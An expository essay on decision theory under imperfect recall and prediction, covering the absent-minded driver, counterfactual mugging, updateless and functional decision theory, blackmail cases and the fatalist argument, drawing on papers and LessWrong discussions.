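*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two theories that avoid this halfway position in opposite ways. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, so a causal reasoner considers changing his action at this exit only, which is Aumann's test. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one performs them. An evidential reasoner takes driving on with probability p now as evidence that he does the same at every exit, including one he may already have passed. If he values the whole journey on that basis,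 he gets 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, so he too chooses 2/3.

The driver does have to consider the payoff of the whole journey. A commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) tried letting the credence follow p and then maximising the payoff expected at an exit. This gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about 0.53. The numerator is twice the journey's expected payoff, 4p − 3p². The error comes from dividing by 1 + p, the average number of exits he reaches, which gives the value of a typical visit to an exit instead of the value of a journey. As the commenter explained, this method counts a journey past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once.

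A policy can pass Aumann's test and still be bad. Tewolde and colleagues describe a longer highway with three identical exits, where leaving at the third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. A driver whose policy is to leave at every exit gets 0. If he drove past the first exit just once, he would leave at the second and still get 0, so his policy passes the test. The best policy, driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit, is worth 8/9. An evidential reasoner would notice that always leaving is a bad policy, since even tossing a fair coin at every exit is worth 0.75.

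Dai listed this as one of the test's drawbacks. Another was that no policy passes the test when the two-exit driver has no coin. He asked why the driver should not remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start and carry it out. His own solution does not use the probability of being at the first exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded by Aumann and his co-authors either. They accepted that a driver might regard his choice as settling only one exit, but saw no compelling reason to rule out other readings. Aumann and his co-authors had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process would convince the driver that his current choice is a one-off and gives no evidence about what he will do when the same circumstances return.

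They also rejected Gilboa's proposal, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), to rewrite such problems so that no agent meets the same situation twice. The driver becomes two agents, who are equally likely to come first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. In one solution of that game, both agents drive on with probability 2/3. In another, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. They get 4 or 0 depending on who comes first, for an average of 2. A single driver can't achieve that, since he would need to know which agent he is.

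In the end Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view of how to resolve the paradox, though they called commitment to the plan that is best from the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also made a more general point in their original paper. In Savage's theory a state does not depend on the act, but "being at the second exit" does, because the driver is only there if he drove past the first. So he can't list his possible locations as states in a table like the one for the omelet and then choose an act, since the act also changes the probabilities of those locations.

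### Credences that move without news

Even if the driver never reconsiders his plan, his expectations change in a strange way. He values the journey at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he is at an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would think 4/3 a fair offer for abandoning the trip while still in the bar, but would refuse it as soon as he reached an exit, although he was certain all along that he would reach one.

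Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain this with a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. At the start, the passenger's credence that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit it is 1/3, because his credence is 2/3 that this is the first exit and 1/3 that it is the second, and 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If a $30 ticket pays $100 when the car passes both exits, he should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy it at every exit.

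These choices don't conflict. Buying at the start means buying one ticket, which is a bad one. Buying at the exits means buying a ticket at each exit he comes to, because he can't tell them apart, and the ticket at the second exit is good enough to make up for the first. The policy is worth

1/2 × (−30) + 1/4 × (−60) + 1/4 × (200 − 60) = $5

In an ordinary state-transition model, an agent's credence in an outcome changes only when the agent learns something, but the passenger's credence changes because he has lost track of where he is.

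Piccione and Rubinstein considered a different way of assigning his credences, in which each complete journey keeps its original probability and divides it equally among the exits on the way. For a driver with p = 2/3, this gives a credence of 2/3 in the first exit instead of 3/5. It doesn't dissolve the paradox, and it makes the plan from the bar fail Aumann's test, since driving on then seems to be worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3. (The same choice between counting visits and counting journeys divides people over the Sleeping Beauty problem.)

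### What does forgetting cost?

With perfect memory, the driver would get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Without it, his best policy yields 4/3 on average, so perfect memory would triple his expected payoff. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines the value of recall as this kind of ratio. For a class of games, it is the highest ratio that games in the class can reach or approach.

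An agent who acts alone and picks the best policy can't lose by remembering, because it can always ignore what it remembers. Memory can do harm when there are other players. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* proves that in some two-player games, giving one player perfect recall can cut both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they were, if they settle on policies that pass the causal test. A borrower who wants two small loans, one after the other, illustrates how this can happen. If he remembers the first loan, he knows the second is the last and has no reason to repay it. The lender foresees this and would refuse the second loan. That leaves the borrower with no reason to repay the first, so she refuses that one too. A borrower who can never tell whether another loan is still to come may find it worthwhile to repay both.

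Partial knowledge can cause problems even for someone acting alone. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who recognises the first exit when he is there, but at the second thinks he could be at either. Board studies this kind of information in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds that the best plan to choose at the bar can then fail Aumann's test, and that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

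Many agents forget without being absentminded. Someone might hide a spare key under one of two flowerpots in the morning, forget which one she chose, and have time to look under only one in the evening. She always knows whether it is morning or evening. Suppose the right-hand pot is safer, so using it both times is worth 2, using the left both times is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. Causal and evidential reasoners agree about her, because she never meets the same situation twice. But "left, left" is stable, since changing only the morning's choice or only the evening's produces a mismatch. Tewolde and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that a stable policy can be worse than the best one by any factor, because "left, left" stays stable even if the 2 becomes a million.

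Forgetting also takes away the shortcut that made state-transition models attractive. With perfect recall, a computer can find a single agent's best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, it has to maximise an expression like 4p − 3p² with many more variables, and Tewolde and colleagues show how to build a forgetful agent's problem around any polynomial. Even deciding whether some policy comes close to a target payoff is NP-complete, a result that draws on work from 1992 and on *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Policies that pass the causal test are easier to find, at least to moderate precision, than those that pass the evidential test, unless the number of actions available in each situation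 has a fixed limit.

Researchers have recently looked for ways around this. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows that any game without absentmindedness has an equivalent in which everything a player forgets traces back to forgetting her own actions, as with the key. Computers can solve such games in polynomial time. The conversion can't always be fast, or the hard games could be solved quickly too, but the paper identifies a new class of games for which the whole procedure is fast.

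Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first benchmark suite for such problems and tested algorithms on 61 instances. Regret matching, a method known mainly from two-player zero-sum games like poker, consistently beat standard methods such as projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. All these algorithms look for policies that no small adjustment can improve. This is roughly Aumann's test, so an algorithm can perform best in this comparison and still settle on "left, left".

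### One agent at two times, or two copies at one time?

Like the woman in the dark room, the player in the two-button game doesn't know what time it is, so her uncertainty is both temporal and indexical. One reader in the 2009 thread asked whether indexical uncertainty always involves amnesia. The reply was that amnesia is only a convenient way to put one mind into the same state in two situations. Copying also does this. Suppose we copy the player in her sleep and wake the two women in identical rooms, each with one set of buttons. Y can pay out only once between them, and both women care only about their joint winnings. Pressing X in both rooms is worth 200p and pressing Y in both is worth 300p − 150p², so the cut-off is 2/3, as before. A coin also helps by the same amount as before.

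Replacing the copy with a friend changes the game, even though there are still two people in two rooms. The friends can agree beforehand that one will press X and the other Y, which is worth 250p. Both should press Y only if p is below 1/3. The game changes because the friends know which of them is which, so their plan can assign different actions to the two presses. Two copies can't do this, and neither can one woman on two visits that she can't tell apart. The commenter who compared worlds to 4D crystals was therefore right about games like this one, where an agent at two times is in the same position as two agents at one time.

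The driver is a harder case for this comparison, because he makes his second decision only if he drove on at the first exit. To turn him into copies, we could have two men each write down "leave" or "drive on" while a machine plays out the journey, reading one man's answer at the first exit and the other's at the second if the journey gets that far. Both men write "drive on" with the same probability p, so the best p is still 2/3 and is still worth 4/3. But both men exist however the journey goes, so each has a credence of 1/2 that his answer is the one for the first exit, whereas the driver had a credence of 3/5 that he was at the first exit. The 2/3 policy also passes Aumann's test with the new credence, because leaving is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 4 = 4/3 and driving on is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/3.

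Dai's post presents the driver's problem as a short program that calls one decision function, then calls it again with a fresh random input if the first answer is "continue". The payoffs are the same whether the two calls represent one man on one evening or two men in separate rooms. Another LessWrong page, *absent minded driver dilemma*, adds that only the driver's poor memory links the decisions. No one like the scrap dealer in the workshop has to predict his plan.

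Researchers use the equivalence in practice. Isbell already read such problems as describing an organisation whose members share one aim and must follow simple instructions at different places and times. Tewolde and colleagues apply the same mathematics to teams that can't communicate, and to AI systems that developers run in several copies or test in simulation before deploying them. A system being tested may be unable to tell the simulation from the real world, and once deployed it has to act without knowing what it did in the test.

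The equivalence has two limits, one of which concerns what the agents want. A woman who forgets her first visit still owns the money from it, but a copy might care only about her own money, and then she has no reason to count the prize she takes from the other copy as a loss. Dai's own example, in which two copies choose between vaccines, avoids this problem by giving them a shared goal.

The other limit is that information travels only from earlier to later. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly forbid their driver any external aid to memory. The puzzle depends on this rule, because a driver who could mark his hand as he passed the first exit would see the mark at the second and get home every time. A mark made at the second exit couldn't help him at the first. Two copies in sealed rooms at the same time can't pass information in either direction, so the rule against notes makes no difference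 to them.

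## Should an agent keep to the overall plan once it knows its situation?

The workshop owner had no reason to abandon her plan in the morning, because scrapping a broken machine was still as good an idea as it had been the evening before. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) described the coin toss that divided Dai's commenters, a case in which a good plan leads to a bad act even though the person forgets nothing. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people very reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. She first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

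Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But after tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing in return. Nesov closes the usual ways out. Omega will never come back, so she has no reputation to protect. She could have made refusal expensive by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if she turned Omega down, but nobody told her about the game in time. Nesov even makes the coin deterministic, so that she can't console herself with a branch of a quantum universe in which it landed heads and another version of her has the money.

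### A payoff that depends on the plan

An ordinary Markov decision process can't describe this game. The states after the toss are "heads" and "tails". In "tails" the player can pay, for a reward of −100, or refuse, for a reward of 0. In "heads" she has nothing to do, so the model must have a single reward for that state. But she receives 10,000 there if she would have paid in "tails" and 0 if she would have refused, even though she never reached "tails".

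Adding her history to the state worked for castling rights and for the driver with two filling stations, but it doesn't help here, because a payer and a refuser have the same history when the coin lands heads. Assigning utilities to whole timelines isn't enough either, because "heads, then $10,000" is equally good whoever lives through it, while her policy affects how probable that timeline is. The formula for the value of a policy, Σ P(τ | π) × U(τ), therefore still works, but we can no longer calculate P(τ | π) by multiplying transition probabilities that depend only on acts. The same problem arose with the scrap dealer who could foresee the workshop owner's plan.

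A modeller could add an earlier stage at which the player picks her policy as an ordinary action. Backward induction would then favour paying. But that stage would give the player a chance to commit herself, which Nesov's player doesn't have.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, change the model instead. In their "Newcomblike decision processes", the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. Once cars that always drive carefully are common, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in. The daily experiment measured the value of driving carefully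 on a given day, which differs from the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Bell and colleagues use a version with smaller numbers, in which the predictor responds to the probability p that she takes one box. Taking one box then earns 10p on average and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is better by 5 whatever her policy is. But the policy as a whole earns

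p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when she always takes one box. The Bellman equation fails here. A player who always takes one box gets 10, but the equation would set the value of her state equal to that of the best available act, which is 15.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a program learns the values of individual acts and increasingly chooses the best one, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one whose acts are all best given that the agent follows it. In the example, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. Aumann's test for the absent-minded driver has the same form as ratifiability. The driver's best policy always passes, but the best policy can fail when there is a predictor.

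Bell and colleagues also note that the best policy can depend on the probability of starting in each state, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. If we treat "heads" and "tails" as the mugging's two starting states, paying is the best policy whenever the probability of heads is above 1/101, but refusing is best if the player is certain to start in "tails". The two sides of the dispute recommend different acts because they assign different probabilities to the starting states.

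*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) keeps the transitions between states ordinary. ("CDT" is causal decision theory.) In its model, the agent's policy instead determines the policies of "dependants", one of which acts in each state. Once the agent has a policy, what follows is an ordinary chain of transitions. In the mugging, one dependant could be the player after tails, and another could be a simulation of her that Omega runs after heads to find out what she would do.

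If the simulation can't tell that it is one, the player is in much the same position as the driver at an exit. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation and cares only about the real player's money. Paying then looks worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, even to a causal reasoner. This argument fails if she knows that Omega predicts from a questionnaire, because she then knows that she is real. It can also lead her to adopt a losing policy. Suppose Omega charges $101 after tails, returns only $100 after heads, and runs two simulations. A player with a credence of 2/3 that she is simulated may pay, because 2/3 × 100 is more than 1/3 × 101. But this calculation counts the same $100 twice, once for each simulation, and the policy of paying loses 50 cents a game on average.

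*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) takes a related approach, in which an environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper proposes measuring how well agents take their own behaviour into account by running them through many such environments.

### Updateless decision theory

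In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed a procedure, later named updateless decision theory, under which an agent pays Omega without having promised to. The agent's decision algorithm, S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. Dai models the world as a program that runs S at certain points and continues according to its outputs. The complete record of one run, called an execution history, is a timeline in computational form.

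The agent may not know which program is its world. It therefore has a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and its utility function ranks combinations of execution histories, one for each program. When S receives X, it considers every possible output and estimates how all the programs would run if S returned that output on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition", a component that Dai leaves unspecified. (It is a further problem to say what it means for a fixed program to return something other than what it does return.)

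McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

EU(Y, given input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The sum is over every combination E of execution histories, and M is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm answered X with Y.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped. The player's balance starts at $100. If the coin is tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the answer is "pay". If the coin is heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would answer to "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". The player's utility is the average of the two final balances. With a perfect predictor, paying gives (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050 and refusing gives $100, so S pays. If Omega is imperfect but equally reliable about payers and refusers, paying is still better as long as Omega is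 right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

The calculation still includes the heads run after S has received "tails", because S never sets the probability of a program or a run to zero. S can ignore programs and runs that don't depend on its answer. It still responds to evidence, as Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best answers are 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers, but S finds them by choosing the output for each input that gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

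Dai soon found a flaw in this version, now called UDT1. Suppose one copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and each must answer A or B. They win a prize only if their answers differ. The copy that sees 1 looks for its own best answer, but that depends on what the other copy answers, and nothing in the situation favours A or B.

UDT1.1 solves this by choosing a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs before looking at the input:

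EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping and then returns what this mapping assigns to its actual input. In the example, two of the four mappings win. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they pick the same winning mapping and read off different answers. One defender of UDT1 replied that an agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would manage without the change. A critic called this cheating, because the designer would have supplied the solution along with the intuition.

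A mapping of this kind is a policy, and UDT1.1 chooses the ex ante optimal one. The numbers help the copies in the way that knowing who was who helped the two friends in the button game. The mugging doesn't need the second version, since only the answer to "tails" affects anyone's money. (Neither version is the end of the matter, as Dai later doubted whether the approach suits indexical values, such as caring about oneself in particular.)

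Under most other theories, the agent refuses to pay. A causal reasoner sees that paying won't bring about any gain. An evidential reasoner already knows that the coin landed tails, so for her paying is no sign of money to come. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives these two verdicts but describes the answer of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" as undefined. LessWrong's later entry on updateless decision theory says that a timeless agent also refuses. Under both theories, the agent considers what it would have committed to in advance, but the timeless agent updates on everything it has observed, including that the coin landed tails.

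### Is the game over?

The commenter who tied expectation to a present state and its possible futures also said the game was over, since giving up $100 here can't gain money in another branch. Another reader of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* turned this into two programming tasks. In the first, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the second, printing 1 either gains you $10,000 or loses you $100, with equal probability. The best program prints 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. This reader saw no reason why one program should be best for both, since someone who knows more about the world can write a better program.

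Nesov replied that whatever the player could write after seeing tails, she could have written beforehand as a clause to run in case of tails. That is true, and in the workshop the best clause is the same whenever the owner writes it. But Omega reads the player's clause and uses it to decide what to pay her after heads. That payment counts when she writes the clause beforehand, but not when she writes it after seeing tails. The reply therefore shows that her answer to tails was always part of a larger policy, but not that she should still judge the answer by what that policy earns once she has seen tails.

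Others appealed to the kind of person one would want to be. If the coin landed heads and Omega told you that you had missed out on $10,000 because it found you would have refused to pay after tails, you would wish you were a payer. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* concluded that if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you have to do X when Y happens. Another answered that the coin has landed and the chance of $10,000 is gone. Both can be right, since it was better to be a payer before the toss, but a player who has seen tails is now better off refusing, even if Omega correctly predicted the refusal.

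A third commenter proposed a more familiar case. A promoter is selling the last two of 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of the two is certain to win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again, and you may want him to do the same another time. The mugging also depends on the winnings being withheld from anyone who wouldn't have paid after a loss, and it isn't clear that Bob would have done that.

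Nesov argued that agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose a fork with equal odds leads either to a world with Ann or to a world with Ben. Ann can produce one unit of what she values or three units of what Ben values, and Ben can produce one unit of what he values or three units of what Ann values. If each serves their own values, the expected amount produced for each set of values, calculated before the fork, is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 units. If each serves the other's values, it is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 units. Nesov held that anyone who pays Omega should also accept this trade.

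One reader objected that Ann can't do anything for Ben, because there is no Ben in her world. Nesov answered that people care about worlds they aren't in, since hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in return for the eternal torture of everyone else after their death. The objector accepted this. Ann can help Ben if he wants forests to survive or strangers to be happy, but not if all he wants is a good dinner for himself.

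The refuser objected that the trade is just a prisoner's dilemma with the prisoners in different worlds. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The refuser argued that everyone knows cooperation would be better, but that knowing this doesn't make it happen. Nesov granted that each party must be able to tell whether the other would keep the bargain. This is hard for Ann, who has to predict someone who never exists in her world. In the mugging, Omega's stipulated powers satisfy this condition.

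### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the theory didn't convince him. He doesn't discuss Omega's coin, but his main objection applies to that case.

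Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well and rarely blackmails anyone who would refuse. You will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is no longer an option.

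The recommendation to refuse depends on the blackmailer being extremely reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and he misjudges payers and refusers equally often, refusing is the better policy only if he makes fewer than about one mistake in 100,000. With a less reliable blackmailer, an agent who plans ahead would pay the dollar too. But Schwarz can stipulate that the blackmailer is reliable enough, and a person who is blackmailed and refuses would still be ruined to save a dollar.

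Defenders of functional decision theory answer that agents who follow it end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusing comes out ahead only if we also count the blackmail that those who refuse never face, which amounts to asking what kind of agent an engineer should build. Even then, the answer depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents who follow the theory.

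He adds a case in which he sees no such advantage. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born. The theory therefore advises him to have children, even though he has already been born and having them will make him miserable.

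In the comments, a reader called artifax objected that these bad outcomes are impossible with a perfect predictor, because a true refuser never receives the blackmailer's letter. With an imperfect predictor they are possible but rare, and the refuser still does better on average. In the case of the man with the father, artifax pointed out that if every generation reasons alike, the family must begin with someone whose existence didn't depend on the argument, and that person would have had no children. He added that no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for holding it. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish refusers often do better across a population, but said he would test a theory on a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about".

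Schwarz's test assumes that how a person got into a situation doesn't matter, and artifax's assumes that it does, so neither is neutral. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his is better. A LessWrong user called dxu tried to resolve the disagreement by arguing that the person reading the blackmailer's letter may be only a hypothetical version of you, inside somebody's prediction, and that your decision determines whether you are hypothetical or real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He is too confident if predictions are simulations that feel like real life to the person inside them, but if they are anything less, dxu's argument doesn't apply to anyone.

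Schwarz would get the benefits of refusing blackmail by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse on ordinary causal grounds, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. The same approach could work for Omega's coin, since a player who values loyalty to her earlier self at more than $100 has a good reason to pay after tails.

### Paying as a commitment

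In one proposal from 2026, that loyalty is the whole explanation. The proposal drops the claim that paying is the rational act and assigns such cases to a separate subject, the study of which commitments are worth making. Everyone in the dispute agrees that a person who can bind herself before Omega makes its prediction should do so. The proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. People who keep this commitment will mostly act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to believe that they are changing the past.

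The proposal is explicit that keeping to the plan can mean knowingly choosing to die. In its hardest case, a woman alone at the end of the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will shower her home with glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb. Omega, a predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion trillion, put it there only because it predicted that she would see the bomb and go right. Before she sees the boxes, she might well commit to going left whatever she finds, since that plan would almost certainly spare her the cleaning at a minute risk of death. If she then finds the bomb, she still takes the left-hand box and burns to death.

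This proposal is probably a better description of how people keep promises than a theory that calls her choice rational. But it settles less than it seems to. If her commitment has changed her so much that she can't go right, she has no decision left to make, and Schwarz has nothing to object to. If she can still go right, she needs a reason not to, and the refuser argued that the advantage of having committed is not a reason once the game is over.

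The timing of a commitment also matters to a causal reasoner. In LessWrong's entry, Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the player. A causal reasoner would commit herself before the scan, since the commitment affects what the scan finds. If Omega scans her on Monday and tosses the coin on Wednesday, a commitment made on Tuesday is too late to affect the prediction, so she has no causal reason to make it. The 2026 proposal plays this down because nobody has yet scanned people closely enough. An updateless agent needs no earlier commitment, and pays even if it first considers the matter after the coin lands tails.

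### Which prior should judge the plan?

The proposal calls its general commitment tautologically good, but what is good to commit to depends on what one expects to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who is just as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box releases No-mega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega, who tosses the coin as before. A payer expects 4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. (The thread gives 9/29, about 0.31, because the commenter who worked it out set Omega's price at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

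No-mega rewards refusers in worlds where Omega never appears. An ordinary agent would ignore No-mega once Omega appeared, but an updateless agent still gives those worlds their original weight. One commenter thought this made the theory absurd, because it used an old prior in place of what the player now knows. The usual defence is that No-mega is an arbitrary invention, and that for every No-mega we can imagine another being who rewards payers. That defence works only if the prior gives the two beings about the same weight, and nobody in the thread derived this.

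The small chance of meeting Omega does not weaken the case for paying. If the agent's prior probability for the whole game was one in a billion, that factor shrinks the expected gain from the $10,000 and the expected loss of the $100 equally. Other possible scenarios do matter, because the same disposition to pay would have different consequences in them.

The trade between forks raises the problem on a larger scale. In the thread, Dai asked whether all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should then adopt one compromise set of preferences. Nesov replied that they could keep their own preferences and cooperate, as long as no group could do better by cooperating only among themselves. Each agent's weight in the bargain would depend on how probable it was and how much it controlled. A sceptic doubted that human values would get a noticeable share, because so many other sets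 of preferences are possible. Without an agreed prior, neither side could calculate the share.

The answer also depends on how much the prior already includes. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi and asks for money if the digit is odd. A player who can't work out the digit might give each answer a credence of 1/2, and by that prior she should pay. A player who had worked it out from the start would give "odd" a credence of 1 and refuse, even though both have the same evidence about the world. Dai described this kind of logical uncertainty as an open problem in his original post, and according to LessWrong's entry, a full statement of the theory needs a good account of it.

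People can also reasonably doubt that the scenario is real. One commenter raised the stakes until Omega was asking for 15 murders, and a reply cited Yudkowsky's rule against such acts, on the ground that you are more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. A person who adopts a policy in advance has to allow for the occasions when she will wrongly believe that she has met Omega.

### Ranking timelines and still refusing

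The mugging has four possible timelines. A player who ranks whole timelines by the money in them can use this table, in which Omega predicts perfectly:

| Timeline | Utility | Probability for a payer | Probability for a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, she pays | −100 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails, she keeps her money | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads, Omega gives her the prize | 10,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads, Omega gives her nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

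An updateless player adds up all four rows and pays. Another player with the same utilities can cross out the two heads rows when she learns the coin landed tails. She then compares −100 with 0 and refuses.

Software can also assign values to whole histories, with or without ordinary updating. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent that assigns returns to whole histories. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected return to a running total that it carries forward, whereas a Bayesian agent drops them.

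For the workshop owner, the total makes no difference. Once she finds that the machine works, the value of the histories in which it broke is the same whatever she does next, and adding the same number to every option leaves their order unchanged. In the special case where the agent has ordinary probabilities for everything, the rule of Aryal and colleagues reduces to Bayesian updating. (The agent otherwise plans for the worst case among the possibilities to which it can't assign probabilities.)

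In the mugging, the ruled-out histories are worth 1/2 × 10,000 = 5,000 to a payer and nothing to a refuser. If the player carries those totals forward, paying scores 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 and refusing scores 0, so the player pays, as long as any later rescaling treats both policies alike. Aryal and colleagues didn't test this case. They ran their agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the opaque one, and it took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate, which is the best policy. They had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it observed nothing before choosing, so the experiment shows that it can compare policies but doesn't test how it updates.

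## What can choosing mean if the timeline is fixed?

The workshop owner's table covers eight timelines, and at most one of them is the actual one. The protester of 2009 complained that a finished history leaves no room for decisions. Written out by premises, this is an old fatalist argument:

1. The history of the world contains my act and everything that comes of it.
2. Nothing in that history can change.
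3. I control something only if I can change it.
4. Therefore I control nothing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who believes in the block universe accepts the first two. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time settle everything that happens later. Even if dice were truly random, the block would still contain exactly one result for each throw. A believer in the block universe who wants to maintain that we have control therefore has to deny that control requires change.

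### Control without change

*Timeless Control* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a lamp to show how an action can determine the future without changing it. The lamp is off at 7:00, somebody flips the switch at 7:01, and the lamp is on at 7:02. The lamp changed between 7:00 and 7:02, but its state at 7:02 did not change, because it was never off at that moment. Flipping the switch determined what that state would be.

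No world, even one with an open future, could satisfy a fatalist who insists that real control means altering 7:02 itself. That would require a second kind of time, meta-time, in which the lamp is "off at 7:02" at 3:00 and "on at 7:02" at 3:01. But each instant of meta-time would then be as fixed as 7:02 was, so control over it would require a third kind of time, and so on without end.

*Timeless Control* adds a case in which you rescue three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30, and at 7:30 someone refuses to give you any credit because the past is now fixed and you can't have chosen differently. Hardly anyone would accept this reasoning. If the rescue still counts as your choice even though the past is fixed, it is hard to see why a fixed future should keep the decision you are about to make from counting as one.

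"It will happen" doesn't imply "it will happen whatever I do", and a person who stops making an effort because the future is fixed has confused the two. Some people resist this because they imagine that your choice at 7:01 and the state of the lamp at 7:02 were written down separately at the dawn of time. The switch would then be irrelevant, since the lamp would be on whatever you did. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes such a world. An alien author writes a novel about the Second World War and re-enacts it with living players, while hidden machines keep events on course. If Hitler refuses his part, the machines change his mind or give some other German dreams of grandeur, so the war comes no matter what anyone decides. In our world, as far as anyone knows, later events come about partly through people's decisions.

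One commenter on *Timeless Control* objected that people who talk about changing the future only mean changing what is likely to happen. The post's view is compatible with this. If a rock is rolling down a hill and nobody interferes, it will reach the bottom. Stopping it changes what would have happened without interference, but not what does happen, because the rock never reaches the bottom in the actual history.

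This reply relies on sentences such as "if you hadn't flipped the switch, the lamp would be dark". Yudkowsky admits that nobody can observe whether such a sentence is true, and he treats it as a mathematical property of a diagram of causes and effects. The timeline contains only one 7:01, and in it you flip the switch, so he still has to explain what the alternative was.

### Options as marks in a plan

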